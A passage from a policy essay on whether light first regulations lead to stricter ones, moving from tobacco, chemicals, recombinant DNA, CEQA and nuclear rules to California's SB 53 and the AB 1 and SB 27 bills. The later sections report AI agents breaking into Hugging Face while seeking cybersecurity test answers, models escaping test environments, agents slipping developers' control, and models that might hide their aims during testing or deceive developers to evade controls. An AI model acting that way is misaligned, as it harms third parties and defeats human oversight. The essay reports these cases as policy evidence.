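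The EPA also struggled to get the evidence. Before it could order a company to test a chemical, it generally had to show that the chemical might pose an unreasonable risk or that many people were exposed to it, which is hard to do without data. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that the agency had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals.

Asbestos should have been the easiest case, because nobody seriously disputed that it caused cancer. The EPA worked on a rule for ten years and in 1989 banned almost all asbestos products in stages. It estimated that the ban would save 148 to 202 lives at a cost of $450 million to $800 million. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*.

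The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous. It objected mainly that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing, when the act required it to start with the least burdensome option and show why each milder measure, such as a warning label, would not be enough. The court also considered the cost for each product. The overall cost per life saved was a few million dollars, but for asbestos pipe it was at least $43 million. The judges noted that toothpicks would cause more than twice as many deaths as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would prevent.

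The EPA could have tried again with a better analysis but didn't, and it banned no other existing chemical under that part of the act for the next 25 years. In 2016 Congress removed the "least burdensome" test, told the EPA to judge a chemical's risk without considering cost, and set deadlines for reviewing chemicals already on the market. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that companies still imported.

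Whether the 1976 chemicals act delayed a stricter rule is much less clear than in the cigarette case. No stricter federal rule was pending at the time, and the act may only have failed to lead to one. It could have caused some delay by letting legislators believe they had dealt with chemicals, much as mild policies reduced support for costly ones in opinion experiments. But Europe began with a similar law in 1979, which also exempted chemicals already in use, and replaced it in 2006 with one that makes companies supply the safety data, so a weak first law doesn't always mean a 40-year wait for a stronger one.

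The weak law also did less damage than it might have, because chemical use could still be limited in other ways. US asbestos use fell by more than 99% from its 1970s peak, largely because victims sued and companies looked for substitutes. States also passed their own chemical restrictions, and by the 2010s the chemical industry preferred a stronger federal law to a growing number of state ones.

### Genetic engineering rules that proved stricter than necessary

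In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique known as recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying, say, genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments. Participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed in February 1975 that most work could resume under safeguards, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976.

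The guidelines sorted experiments by estimated danger. The safest needed only ordinary laboratory practice, while the most dangerous permitted ones needed sealed cabinets and airlocks. Researchers also had to use weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory, and the guidelines banned a few kinds of experiment. They were binding only on institutions that took NIH money, though companies complied voluntarily. The rules delayed some research by months or years, which made them more burdensome than SB 53 but lighter than the alternatives under discussion.

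Scientists wanted the guidelines partly because they were worried and partly because they wanted to get back to work without a law. A law was a real possibility. Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT in 1976, and in 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. One, from Senator Edward Kennedy, would have created a national commission to license and inspect laboratories. None of the bills passed. Scientists lobbied hard against them and could point out that the guidelines were already working.

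Meanwhile, specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, whatever genes it received. In 1979 researchers reported a direct test, in which they put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into bacteria and gave the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the guidelines in several steps from 1978 to 1982, until most experiments were exempt, but it rejected a proposal to make the remaining rules voluntary.

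The 1976 NIH guidelines did not lead to a licensing commission, and they probably made one less likely by giving Congress a reason not to act. But the case also looks like a success, because the light rules were enough for a legislator who wanted strict ones only if the danger was real. A licensing law passed in 1977 would have rested on fears that researchers had largely answered within five years, and it would have been harder to loosen than the guidelines were. The experiments for which NIH relaxed its rules have caused no known epidemic.

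The historian Susan Wright gives a more critical account in *Molecular Politics* (1994), arguing that scientists who wanted fewer controls overstated how broadly the reassuring findings applied, and that the promise of a new industry also influenced the decision. The guidelines also covered only accidents, not the deliberate use of genetic engineering for weapons. Both criticisms would apply to an AI rule if the developers supplied most of the evidence and also decided what it meant.

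### Warning signs in the text of a rule

Someone reading these rules on the day they took effect could have noticed several features that would shape what came next.

| Feature | Cigarette labels, 1965 | Chemicals, 1976 | Recombinant DNA, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-emption | Barred other required warnings | Limited state rules mainly where the EPA had acted | None |
| Support from those it covered | Companies sought the law | Companies accepted it after opposing stronger versions | Scientists proposed the rules |
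| Burden of proof | Not an issue, because Congress fixed the wording | On the regulator at every step | Largely on those who wanted looser rules |
| Power to revise | Only Congress could change the label | Existed but was very hard to use | NIH could change the rules itself |

Industry sponsorship is the least reliable of these signs, since the people covered by the DNA guidelines had asked for them. Sponsorship is more worrying when the sponsors get protection in return. The cigarette companies got rid of a strict rule that was about to take effect, whereas OpenAI faced no such rule and lobbied against SB 53.

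Industries usually demand pre-emption of state or local rules in return for consenting to regulation. By January 1986, 26 states had passed laws requiring warnings on chewing tobacco and snuff. The manufacturers then negotiated a federal warning that could override them, according to *Origins in the USA in the 1980s of the warning*. The chemical industry likewise won new limits on state rules in the 2016 reform. *Legal Preemption and the Prevention of Chronic Conditions* gives the example of a 2008 California law on nutritional information in restaurants that displaced local ones.

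Companies reasonably want a single set of rules, because complying with differing ones costs money. Replacing those rules with a single one can be worthwhile if the new rule is strict. According to the same article, Congress's 1990 ban on smoking on nearly all domestic flights replaced a variety of state restrictions. A light rule that pre-empts others is much worse for supporters of a strict one, because it removes the places where the strict one might pass first.

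Federal pre-emption does less harm to the prospects of stronger rules if it has an expiry date. Suppose a stronger state rule has a 10% chance of passing each year. Without a ban on state rules, it would have a 34% chance of passing within four years. A four-year ban removes that chance, but the rule can still pass afterwards. A permanent ban removes nearly all of the chance that it ever passes. The FTC and California could threaten the cigarette companies in 1969 only because the Senate had refused to make the ban on advertising rules permanent. Supporters of strict AI rules have the same reason to care whether any federal pre-emption expires.

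A heavy burden of proof is easier to miss, because a law that lets a regulator ban something looks strong. The words "least burdensome" probably sounded harmless in 1976. One way to check for this problem is to list what the regulator would have to prove to act against the most obvious danger. A law that makes it hard to act even against asbestos will be of little use against a risk that experts still dispute, as many AI risks are.

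Even a strict law can leave a regulator unable to revise it. In 2009 Congress ordered graphic warnings on cigarette packs and specified the text of nine. The FDA later issued a rule with eleven. In August 2026 a federal appeals court kept that rule on hold because it found that the agency had probably exceeded its authority, according to FBT Gibbons' *FDA's Graphic Warnings Rule for Cigarette Packaging Remains on Hold*. Willett (2026) wrote for the court that Congress had given the FDA "only limited, conditional authority" to adjust the warnings. American packs therefore still carry the small printed warnings that Congress chose in 1984.

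A power to revise a rule can also be used to weaken it. NIH used its power to loosen the DNA guidelines, and a regulator that can lower an AI law's compute threshold without a new vote can usually raise it too. Supporters of a stronger rule who ask for this flexibility are betting that the evidence, or at least officials' interpretation of it, will favour them.

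## When did a rule grow beyond what its authors intended?

Two American cases give opponents of light AI rules their best evidence. The California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) of 1970 began by requiring reports and became a way for almost anyone to delay a building project. Safety rules for nuclear power tightened so often in the 1970s and 1980s that some companies had to rebuild parts of plants they hadn't finished. In both cases, much of the growth came from courts and regulators, without legislators first voting for a stronger rule. Researchers disagree about how much harm this growth did.

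### An undefined word in California's environmental law

CEQA required state and local agencies to write an environmental impact report before carrying out a project that might significantly affect the environment. The report had to cover the likely damage, ways to reduce it, and alternatives to the project. But the act did not define "project". A reader could reasonably have thought it meant the government's own work, such as roads and dams.

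In 1971 Mono County gave a developer a permit for condominiums at Mammoth Lakes without writing a report. Residents sued, and in September 1972 the state Supreme Court ruled that the word "project" in the act included private building that needed a government permit. Mosk (1972), in *Friends of Mammoth v. Board of Supervisors*, wrote for the majority that legislators wanted the act to give "the fullest possible protection to the environment" that its wording reasonably allowed.

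The ruling may not have gone beyond what the act's authors intended. Its principal author, Assemblyman John Knox, swore that he had always meant it to cover private building permits, while another legislator, Carley Porter, said it did not cover them. The attorney general agreed with Knox, and the legislature's lawyers agreed with Porter. The court put little weight on either legislator's account and relied instead on the purposes written into the act.

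Legislators could have reversed the ruling. Rossmann (1997) recounts in *The 25-Year Legacy of Friends of Mammoth* that they instead allowed a four-month transition and then wrote the court's reading into law. In 1976 they also extended agencies' duty from writing a report to acting on it, by endorsing a footnote in the ruling which said that agencies should not approve a harmful project if they could feasibly reduce the harm or choose an alternative.

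Rossmann, who was a clerk at the court when it took the case, considers this growth a success. The day after the ruling, the district attorney of Inyo County learned that CEQA existed and wondered whether it applied to Los Angeles, which was pumping more and more groundwater from the county's Owens Valley. The county sued. Los Angeles had approved the aqueduct for this water seven years before CEQA, but a court still required a report on the extra pumping. By the time the county's lawsuit ended in 1997, the city had agreed to share decisions about the valley's water and to restore a river's flow for the first time since 1913. Rossmann represented the county for 21 years, so this is the winning side's account. A developer could describe the same lawsuit as 25 years of litigation over an aqueduct approved before the law existed.

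### What did the lawsuits do to housing?

According to the Hoover Institution's *What is CEQA?*, only about 1% of projects, or roughly 500 a year, need a full impact report under CEQA. But anyone can sue over an allegedly inadequate review, and contested reports routinely take years because courts have declined to enforce a nominal one-year limit. LAist reports that unions, competing businesses and neighbourhood groups that oppose new apartments all use the law.

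Critics and defenders of CEQA cite very different figures for its effect on housing. Hernandez (2023), in *In the Name of the Environment Part III*, examined CEQA lawsuits filed in state courts from 2019 to 2021 and found that housing was the top target among private projects. The Bay Area Council's *Piling On* highlights the study's figure for 2020, when lawsuits sought to block about 48,000 approved homes, just under half of what the state builds in a year. Many of those homes may still have gone ahead. The Rose Foundation (2021), by contrast, argues that lawsuits are rare and compliance costs relatively small. A later report it commissioned estimated that 1.9% of projects requiring CEQA review documents faced a lawsuit between 2013 and 2021.

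*Examining Entitlement in California to Inform Policy and Process* (O'Neill-Hutson, Biber and colleagues, 2022), a study for the state's air regulator, looked at housing approvals more directly. It covered every development of five or more homes that 20 cities and counties approved from 2014 to 2017. Opponents took fewer than 3% of the projects to court, although those projects contained 6.9% of the homes. About 70% of the lawsuits also relied on local land-use law, so many might have gone ahead without CEQA. The median time to approve similar housing differed by more than 20 months between neighbouring cities that used identical environmental reviews. The researchers therefore put most of the blame on local zoning and approval procedures. For example, only 3.19% of San Diego's zoned land allows dense housing.

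But a study of approved projects can't count the ones that developers never proposed because they feared a lawsuit. Suppose 100 developers want to build, 20 give up for that reason, and opponents sue two of the other 80. The litigation rate is only 2.5%, yet the law has stopped a fifth of the projects. Legal Planet's *What is the role of CEQA in California's housing crisis?* (2018) accepts that such a deterrent may exist and explains that it would be very hard to measure. CEQA probably reduced housing construction, but nobody knows by how much, and local rules were probably a bigger obstacle.

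### The cuts of 2025

For decades legislators made only small exceptions to CEQA. In 2013 Darrell Steinberg, then a state senator, tried and failed to pass a broader reform. He later jokingly called it the "How to Make No Friends Act", LAist reports. In 2024 the Little Hoover Commission, a state oversight body, still called CEQA "an essential tool" but recommended six limited reforms, according to *Little Hoover Commission Recommends Preserving but Reforming CEQA* (Greenwald, 2024). One was a broad exemption for infill housing, or homes built within existing urban areas.

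On 30 June 2025 Newsom signed two bills, AB 130 and SB 131, which created ten new exemptions, according to Manatt's *Major CEQA Reform Bills Exempt Variety of Residential and Nonresidential Projects*. The exemptions cover projects including qualifying infill housing, health clinics, childcare and advanced manufacturing. Golub, Leaderman and colleagues (2025) add that officials now have 30 days to approve or reject a qualifying housing project, and that projects that narrowly miss an exemption face a more limited review. The Assembly passed AB 130 unanimously. Legislators can therefore cut back a rule that has grown too far, though in this case they did so only after 55 years and during a severe housing shortage.

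Californians chose not to go much further in November 2026, when they rejected Proposition 45, which would have set deadlines for reviewing "essential" projects, such as housing and water supply, and for lawsuits over them. *Californians vote to keep environmental protections, even with the red tape* (Reyes-Velarde, 2026) reports that the vote was 55.7% to 44.3% against the measure with about 76% of votes counted, although supporters had spent $41 million and opponents $30 million.

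The law has benefits. Legal Planet's *Reforming CEQA Part 1* (2026) argues that environmental review can consider the combined harm from many sources, such as several pollutants in one neighbourhood, which ordinary regulation handles poorly. But the vote also fits the opponents' fear, because a rule that has grown has defenders who will pay to keep it.

### What OpenAI's letter argued

OpenAI compared AI regulation to CEQA in a letter to Newsom dated 11 August 2025, and Albergotti's article for Semafor linked the comparison to the companies' fear of a slippery slope. The letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), makes a narrower argument and never mentions SB 53. Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, mainly asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code of practice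 or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency.

Lehane mentioned CEQA in one sentence of the letter, just after a request to protect start-ups from liability and from compliance duties that larger companies can more easily bear. He wrote that nobody wanted to "inadvertently" create a CEQA "for AI innovation" that would make California fall behind other states or countries. He didn't describe how CEQA grew or argue that a light rule would lead to a strict one.

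OpenAI also objected more to duplicated and inconsistent duties than to safety duties themselves. It described the EU code's requirements as similar to many that California was considering, and a year later it asked California to strengthen SB 53. The history of CEQA supports a stronger argument against light rules than OpenAI's.

### Nuclear plants that cost more each time

American companies used to need one permit to start building a nuclear plant and a separate licence to run it, so regulators could ask for changes in between. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* describes how safety rules multiplied in the 1970s and 1980s. Plants needed more materials and labour, and in the worst cases builders had to redo work because standards had changed during construction. Regulators wrote some of the rules in response to accidents, such as a 1975 fire that burned a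 room full of cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and they added many more after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

Even a cheap change could be expensive if it caused a delay. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* explains that utilities borrowed heavily to build plants and earned nothing from them until they opened. A utility that had borrowed $2 billion at 10% interest would owe another $200 million for each year of delay.

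The requirement that nuclear operators keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) has no fixed end point, and it can mean going well below the legal limit. If plants become cheaper to build, a regulator can decide that further precautions are now reasonable, and the savings disappear. Devanney's *Where did the turnkey contracts go* argues that companies cannot promise a fixed price under such a standard. Its main example is Westinghouse, which agreed to a fixed price for two reactors in Georgia and went bankrupt after the regulator changed its rule on aircraft impacts. But the project also had serious construction problems, so the rule change was not the only cause.

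Studies disagree about how much of the increase in American nuclear construction costs came from regulation. Citing a comparison of seven countries, Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* attributes the increase largely to the rules that followed Three Mile Island. Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, found several causes in 50 years of American data. Over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs, such as supervising workers on site. According to MIT's *Study identifies reasons for soaring nuclear plant cost overruns in the U.S*, safety rules explained some of the excess. It also reports that later plants built to an existing design cost more than the first, although experience should have made them cheaper.

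These findings conflict less than they seem to. Stricter rules can require more inspections and therefore more supervisors, so regulation may have caused some of the soft costs. But the American Nuclear Society notes that a government report showed costs rising in 1968, a decade before Three Mile Island. Regulation clearly made nuclear plants more expensive, but so did poor management and design, and nobody has convincingly shown how much each contributed. The Cato Institute, which is usually sceptical of regulation, adds that nobody knows whether the extra safety was worth the cost.

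### Could a temporary limit on AI become permanent?

Some critics of an AI pause cite nuclear power to argue that a limited restriction can become a ban. In 2023 one of them estimated a 10% to 50% chance of an indefinite legal restriction on advanced AI, meaning one with no fixed end date that would delay the technology's spread by more than ten years.

Regulation could halt advanced AI in three ways. Governments could ban it outright. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the 2011 Fukushima accident, when a three-month nuclear moratorium became part of a plan to close every reactor. Or regulators could add requirements until AI was legal only in theory, much like American nuclear power, where companies may still build plants but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

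The argument also gives a reason an AI pause would be unusually hard to end. Nobody knows how to prove that an AI system is safe, partly because a dangerous one might hide its aims during testing. If the law required proof, researchers might need decades to supply it. Meanwhile chips would keep improving, so developers could suddenly train far more powerful systems when the pause ended. The longer the pause lasted, the more dangerous lifting it would seem. But keeping it in place would delay new medicines and economic growth, and as training became cheaper, governments might need worldwide surveillance to enforce it.

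People who favour a pause reply that governments would end it under competitive pressure once companies in countries with laxer rules caught up. The critic's own argument that a long pause would probably be impossible without a world government partly supports this. They also reply that restrictions could last indefinitely without covering everything, because regulators could allow particular systems once researchers had shown them to be safe. Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone may also consider a delay of several decades well worthwhile.

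Past moratoriums provide mixed evidence. Scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA within a year, while the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests led to a 1963 treaty that still bans most of them. Germany's moratorium after Fukushima is a weaker example than it looks, because it returned the country to an earlier policy with strong public support. Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2002, and a new government had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before Fukushima.

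The critic argued against long pauses but was sympathetic to mandatory liability insurance and licences for deploying powerful AI systems. Both would be much more burdensome than SB 53. So someone can fear an indefinite ban and still support a stricter rule than the one California passed.

### Which of these features does SB 53 have?

CEQA and the nuclear rules had several features that helped them to grow:

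| Feature | CEQA | US nuclear power | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended duty | Yes: agencies must reduce significant harm where feasible | Yes: ALARA has no fixed end point | Partly: companies must follow their safety frameworks, but they choose the precautions |
| Private lawsuits | Anyone can sue over a review | Opponents could challenge licences | Few: only the attorney general can seek fines, though employees can sue over retaliation |
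| Ceiling on compliance cost | None | None | None, though fines stop at $1 million per violation |
| Work must wait for approval | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agency that takes blame for accidents but not for delay | Less important, because courts do most of the enforcing | Yes | Weak: an agency receives reports but can't hold up a model |

The last feature is that regulators have an incentive to delay. A regulator will be blamed for approving a reactor that later melts down, but if it delays a safe reactor for five years, customers pay more for electricity and few of them know why. A cautious official will therefore tend to ask for another study before approving a reactor.

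The need for approval matters most because it allows the other features to delay a project. A lawsuit over a CEQA review can stop construction, whereas a lawsuit over a safety framework under SB 53 would leave the company free to keep training its model. Courts also have less room to widen SB 53's coverage than they had with CEQA's undefined word "project", because SB 53 identifies developers by computing power and revenue. Its coverage can still grow without an amendment, though, because the compute threshold stays fixed as developers use more computing power.

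AB 1 would add some of the missing features. Its emergency orders could interrupt a company's work, and the agency issuing them would have more to fear from an accident than from a delay. The CEQA and nuclear cases are therefore better arguments against drafting AB 1 carelessly than against SB 53 as it stands.

Still, opponents who expect a rule to grow this way can reasonably object to it even if its paperwork is trivial. Investors can likewise count part of a stronger rule's cost as soon as the first rule passes.

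Supporters of strict AI rules shouldn't count all such growth as a gain, either. Infill housing lets people live closer to work and drive less, yet opponents used an environmental law to fight it. If competitors or campaigners could delay an AI model by finding a missing page in its safety framework, the rule would cost developers much more without making the model any safer.

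## What has happened to the first light AI rules?

California passed a light law on frontier AI in September 2025, and by December 2026 its legislators had introduced bills that would go much further. Supporters of light initial rules hope for this sequence. But none of the bills has passed, and AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in the summer of 2026, which may explain the bills better than the earlier law does. Other early AI rules have fared worse. A new US president revoked one, and the EU and Colorado moved to postpone parts of theirs before they took effect.

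### From a veto to a light law

California first tried a strict bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047. It would have made large AI companies liable for catastrophic harm that their models caused, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. From 2026, it would also have required annual independent audits and let the attorney general see the unredacted reports, according to LegiPlex's *California 2023-2024 Regular Session*. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading, and convened a working group to provide one.

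The group published its report in June 2025. One of its leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047, yet Transformer found that the recommendations mostly matched the vetoed bill, except on legal liability. In July Wiener expanded SB 53, a narrower bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, into a transparency law based on the report.

SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, which it defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a safety framework and reports on new models. It must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false statements about any of this.

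Wiener made many concessions to get the bill passed. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists them:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | SB 53 after the September 2025 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue at which the heavier duties start | $100 million | $500 million |
| Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
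| Who can change which developers the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |
| Incidents that companies must report | Some that had caused no harm | In several categories, only those that had caused harm |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Published | Summarised for the state in confidence |
| Protected whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees |

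The concessions on incidents and internal models turned out to matter most, because companies were still testing the models that caused alarm in 2026, and no one reported that those models had injured anybody.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Singer and colleagues credit SB 53 with inspiring both, but its influence probably differed a lot between the two states.

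New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53, but legislators rewrote the act in 2026 to match California's law more closely. The original bill required outside evaluations of models, while the final act only requires developers to disclose whether they used any. California's light law seems to have given New York a reason to weaken that requirement, though New York kept a stricter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. Companies would have pressed for changes anyway, but they could point to a milder law already in force in their home state.

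Illinois legislators chose a stricter rule than California's. Their law, SB 315, makes outside evaluations mandatory, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The comparison runs to June 2026 and describes the bill as recently approved, so legislators acted before the best-known AI hacking incident, which happened in July.

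This may be the best evidence so far that SB 53 helped a stronger rule pass, though in another state. It is still thin, because legislators already had a new reason for concern after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. A Michigan bill also included mandatory evaluations but was not close to passing.

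CSIS found that modest state bills had become law while the most burdensome had failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which was one of its most controversial parts. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan included this requirement, so after two years state legislation had still not moved towards SB 1047 on the issue that companies disliked most.

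### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

According to Transformer, Politico reported in August 2025 that OpenAI, which was then resisting SB 53, had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party over the previous year.

California later filed a complaint alleging that about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days (summarised in Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents gained access to five customer datasets.

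The next month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring monitoring during training and stronger cybersecurity throughout development, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported.

By then OpenAI had complied with SB 53 for almost eight months, and it may have found the law less burdensome than it had feared. But it asked for rules against the kind of failure it had just suffered, which suggests that the attack did much more than SB 53 to change its position. SB 53 made the request easier to phrase, because the company could propose additions to an existing law. The request was still a large change from a year earlier, when OpenAI had argued that California should defer to other governments.

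### The state prepares a stricter system

In September 2026, Newsom signed two auditing laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that set what his office called the country's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* (2026). His office's summary describes the laws as organising the supply of auditors. Whether frontier developers must use these auditors remained open.

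In an executive order that month, Newsom told agencies to implement both laws quickly and asked a group of experts how to update the state's AI safety laws. The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommended that the state require independent testing and set minimum safety standards, instead of letting companies write their own as SB 53 does. It also recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

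The boldest recommendation would give the state the power to cap the development and use of *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's announcement based the recommendations mainly on companies' efforts to use AI to build new AI and on dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments.

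Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the next governor will decide whether to sign most later bills. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier AI, urged Newsom to call a special session or use the state's existing powers instead of waiting.

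### AB 1 would rewrite SB 53

On 7 December, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, legislators introduced several bills that would go beyond it. AB 1 would amend SB 53 and rename it the ASSURE Act.

Under SB 53, a developer assesses its models according to its own framework. AB 1 would require developers to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risks, including RSI, before using it internally and again before releasing it. The state would also assign embedded evaluators to the largest developers. Unlike a yearly audit, which examines a company's records afterward, an embedded evaluator could watch a training run while there is still time to stop it.

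With its new emergency orders, California's Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek.

AB 1 would reverse several of the 2025 concessions. It would bring back mandatory outside checks and widen the definition of a reportable incident to cover the kind of attack seen that summer. It would also lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, which would bring in more models from developers already covered and perhaps some new developers. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill subject to technical fixes, says it brings SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place".

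### SB 27 would slow AI research

SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would go further by limiting how companies use their own computers. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research and have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe two main limits, both due to start on 1 April 2027:

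- A cap on the share of a company's computing power that it may use for frontier AI research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research.
- A waiting period after a company finishes changing a model, during which it may test the model or sell access to it but may not use it to automate frontier research.

The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank, so nobody can yet say how much it would slow progress.

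The first limit caps research as a share of a company's computing power, so a company could meet it by growing as well as by cutting research. Suppose a company uses 60 of its 100 units for research, and the cap is 40%. It could cut research to 40 units, or keep all 60 by expanding to 150 units and using the other 90 to serve customers. The cap would slow research most at companies that cannot quickly get more chips or customers.

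If the waiting period lasted three months, a company could sell a new model immediately, but the AI agents helping its own researchers would have to run on models at least three months old. This would matter little if AI gave researchers only modest help, but a great deal if AI did most of the research, because each new model would then have to wait three months before it could start building the next one.

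From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could also limit the pace of AI progress in other ways or require companies to devote a minimum amount of computing power to safety. Companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power among research, safety and customers.

Lifland and colleagues want AI development to slow down and have advised one of the bill's sponsors, so their criticisms of the bill are more informative than their enthusiasm. The limits cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, so a company could avoid them by doing research with smaller models, which keep getting better. A start-up could use a developer's newest model for AI research during the waiting period and then share the results with that developer. Independent verification of the monthly reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap. They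 think the bill might delay dangerous systems by about a year, but call that estimate quite optimistic.

A third bill, SB 11, would impose a moratorium. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package introduced the same day that would temporarily halt work on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. SB 11 seems likely to be part of that package. If so, its moratorium would apply only to self-improving AI, an especially risky kind of development.

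| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AB 1 | SB 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations |
| Companies with the heaviest duties | Those spending over $100 million to train a model | Revenue over $500 million | Over $100 million a year on frontier research | Over $1 billion a year on frontier research |
| Outside checks | Yearly audits | None required | State-assigned evaluators inside the company | Verified monthly reports, from October 2028 |
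| Power to stop or slow work | Companies must be able to shut models down | None | State can suspend training, use or release | Limits on computing power for research and on internal use of new models |
| Status on 9 December 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Introduced | Introduced |

*California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* (White, 2026) reports that California's legislative session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027. SB 27's April start date would be extremely early, because a law passed in a regular session normally takes effect the following January. Legislators can bring it into force sooner only with a two-thirds vote in each house.

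### Did SB 53 lead to the new bills?

SB 53 probably saved legislators some work. The best evidence is AB 1, which builds on SB 53's text and reporting system. SB 27 also relies on the office that SB 53 brought into AI regulation.

SB 53 may have saved California legislators less work than it seems. SB 1047 was already a complete, strict bill, with outside audits and a shutdown requirement, and both houses had passed it. Without SB 53, legislators could have revised SB 1047 after the 2026 incidents. SB 53's more distinctive contribution was a working system in which companies already file reports and officials read them.

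The timing suggests that the incidents, rather than SB 53, revived interest in shutdown requirements. In June 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for six months, none of the newer state bills that CSIS examined required companies to be able to shut their models down. Hugging Face was attacked in July, and by November California's own report recommended giving officials the power to order a shutdown. Shutdown requirements had been losing support for two years, but they returned in a stronger form within months of the attack. This fits Mowshowitz's view that the limits of acceptable debate had been "overcome by events".

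SB 53 could still have contributed if its reports had revealed those events. The copy of the law in AGORA says timely reporting is essential so that authorities learn promptly of risks to public safety. But no public evidence shows that SB 53 reports revealed any of the facts that drove the new bills. OpenAI itself disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says much of what people know about the summer's incidents comes from companies' voluntary reports.

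Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Bauer-Kahan says only that it is unclear whether the law covered it. The doubt comes from the law's definitions. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Property damage counts if it exceeds $1 billion. A company must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and does not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents at Hugging Face hurt nobody, and they were taking a cybersecurity test. A lawyer could argue about whether the deception rule applies, but the other two clearly do not.

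State investigators learned much more by asking OpenAI directly. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta sued under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both of which long predate SB 53.

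Legislators had seen little evidence from SB 53 when they introduced the new bills. The Office of Emergency Services is due to give them its first anonymised summary of incident reports in January 2027, a few weeks after the bills were introduced. Officials may have learned something useful earlier, because the office receives confidential reports and the state consulted it for the November recommendations. But nobody has said publicly that such reports influenced those recommendations. The law's first year therefore provides little support for defending SB 53 as a source of better evidence.

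Legislators used the gap in SB 53 to argue for AB 1, but this does not show that SB 53 made a stronger law more likely. If SB 53 had failed in 2025, the same legislators could have argued that California had no frontier AI law, which might have been a stronger argument after the attack.

The concession that narrowed the list of reportable incidents also helped create the gap. Wiener may have needed that concession to pass the bill, so the bill's supporters may have had to choose between a law that would not cover the 2026 incidents and no law. Nobody can observe what would have happened with no law.

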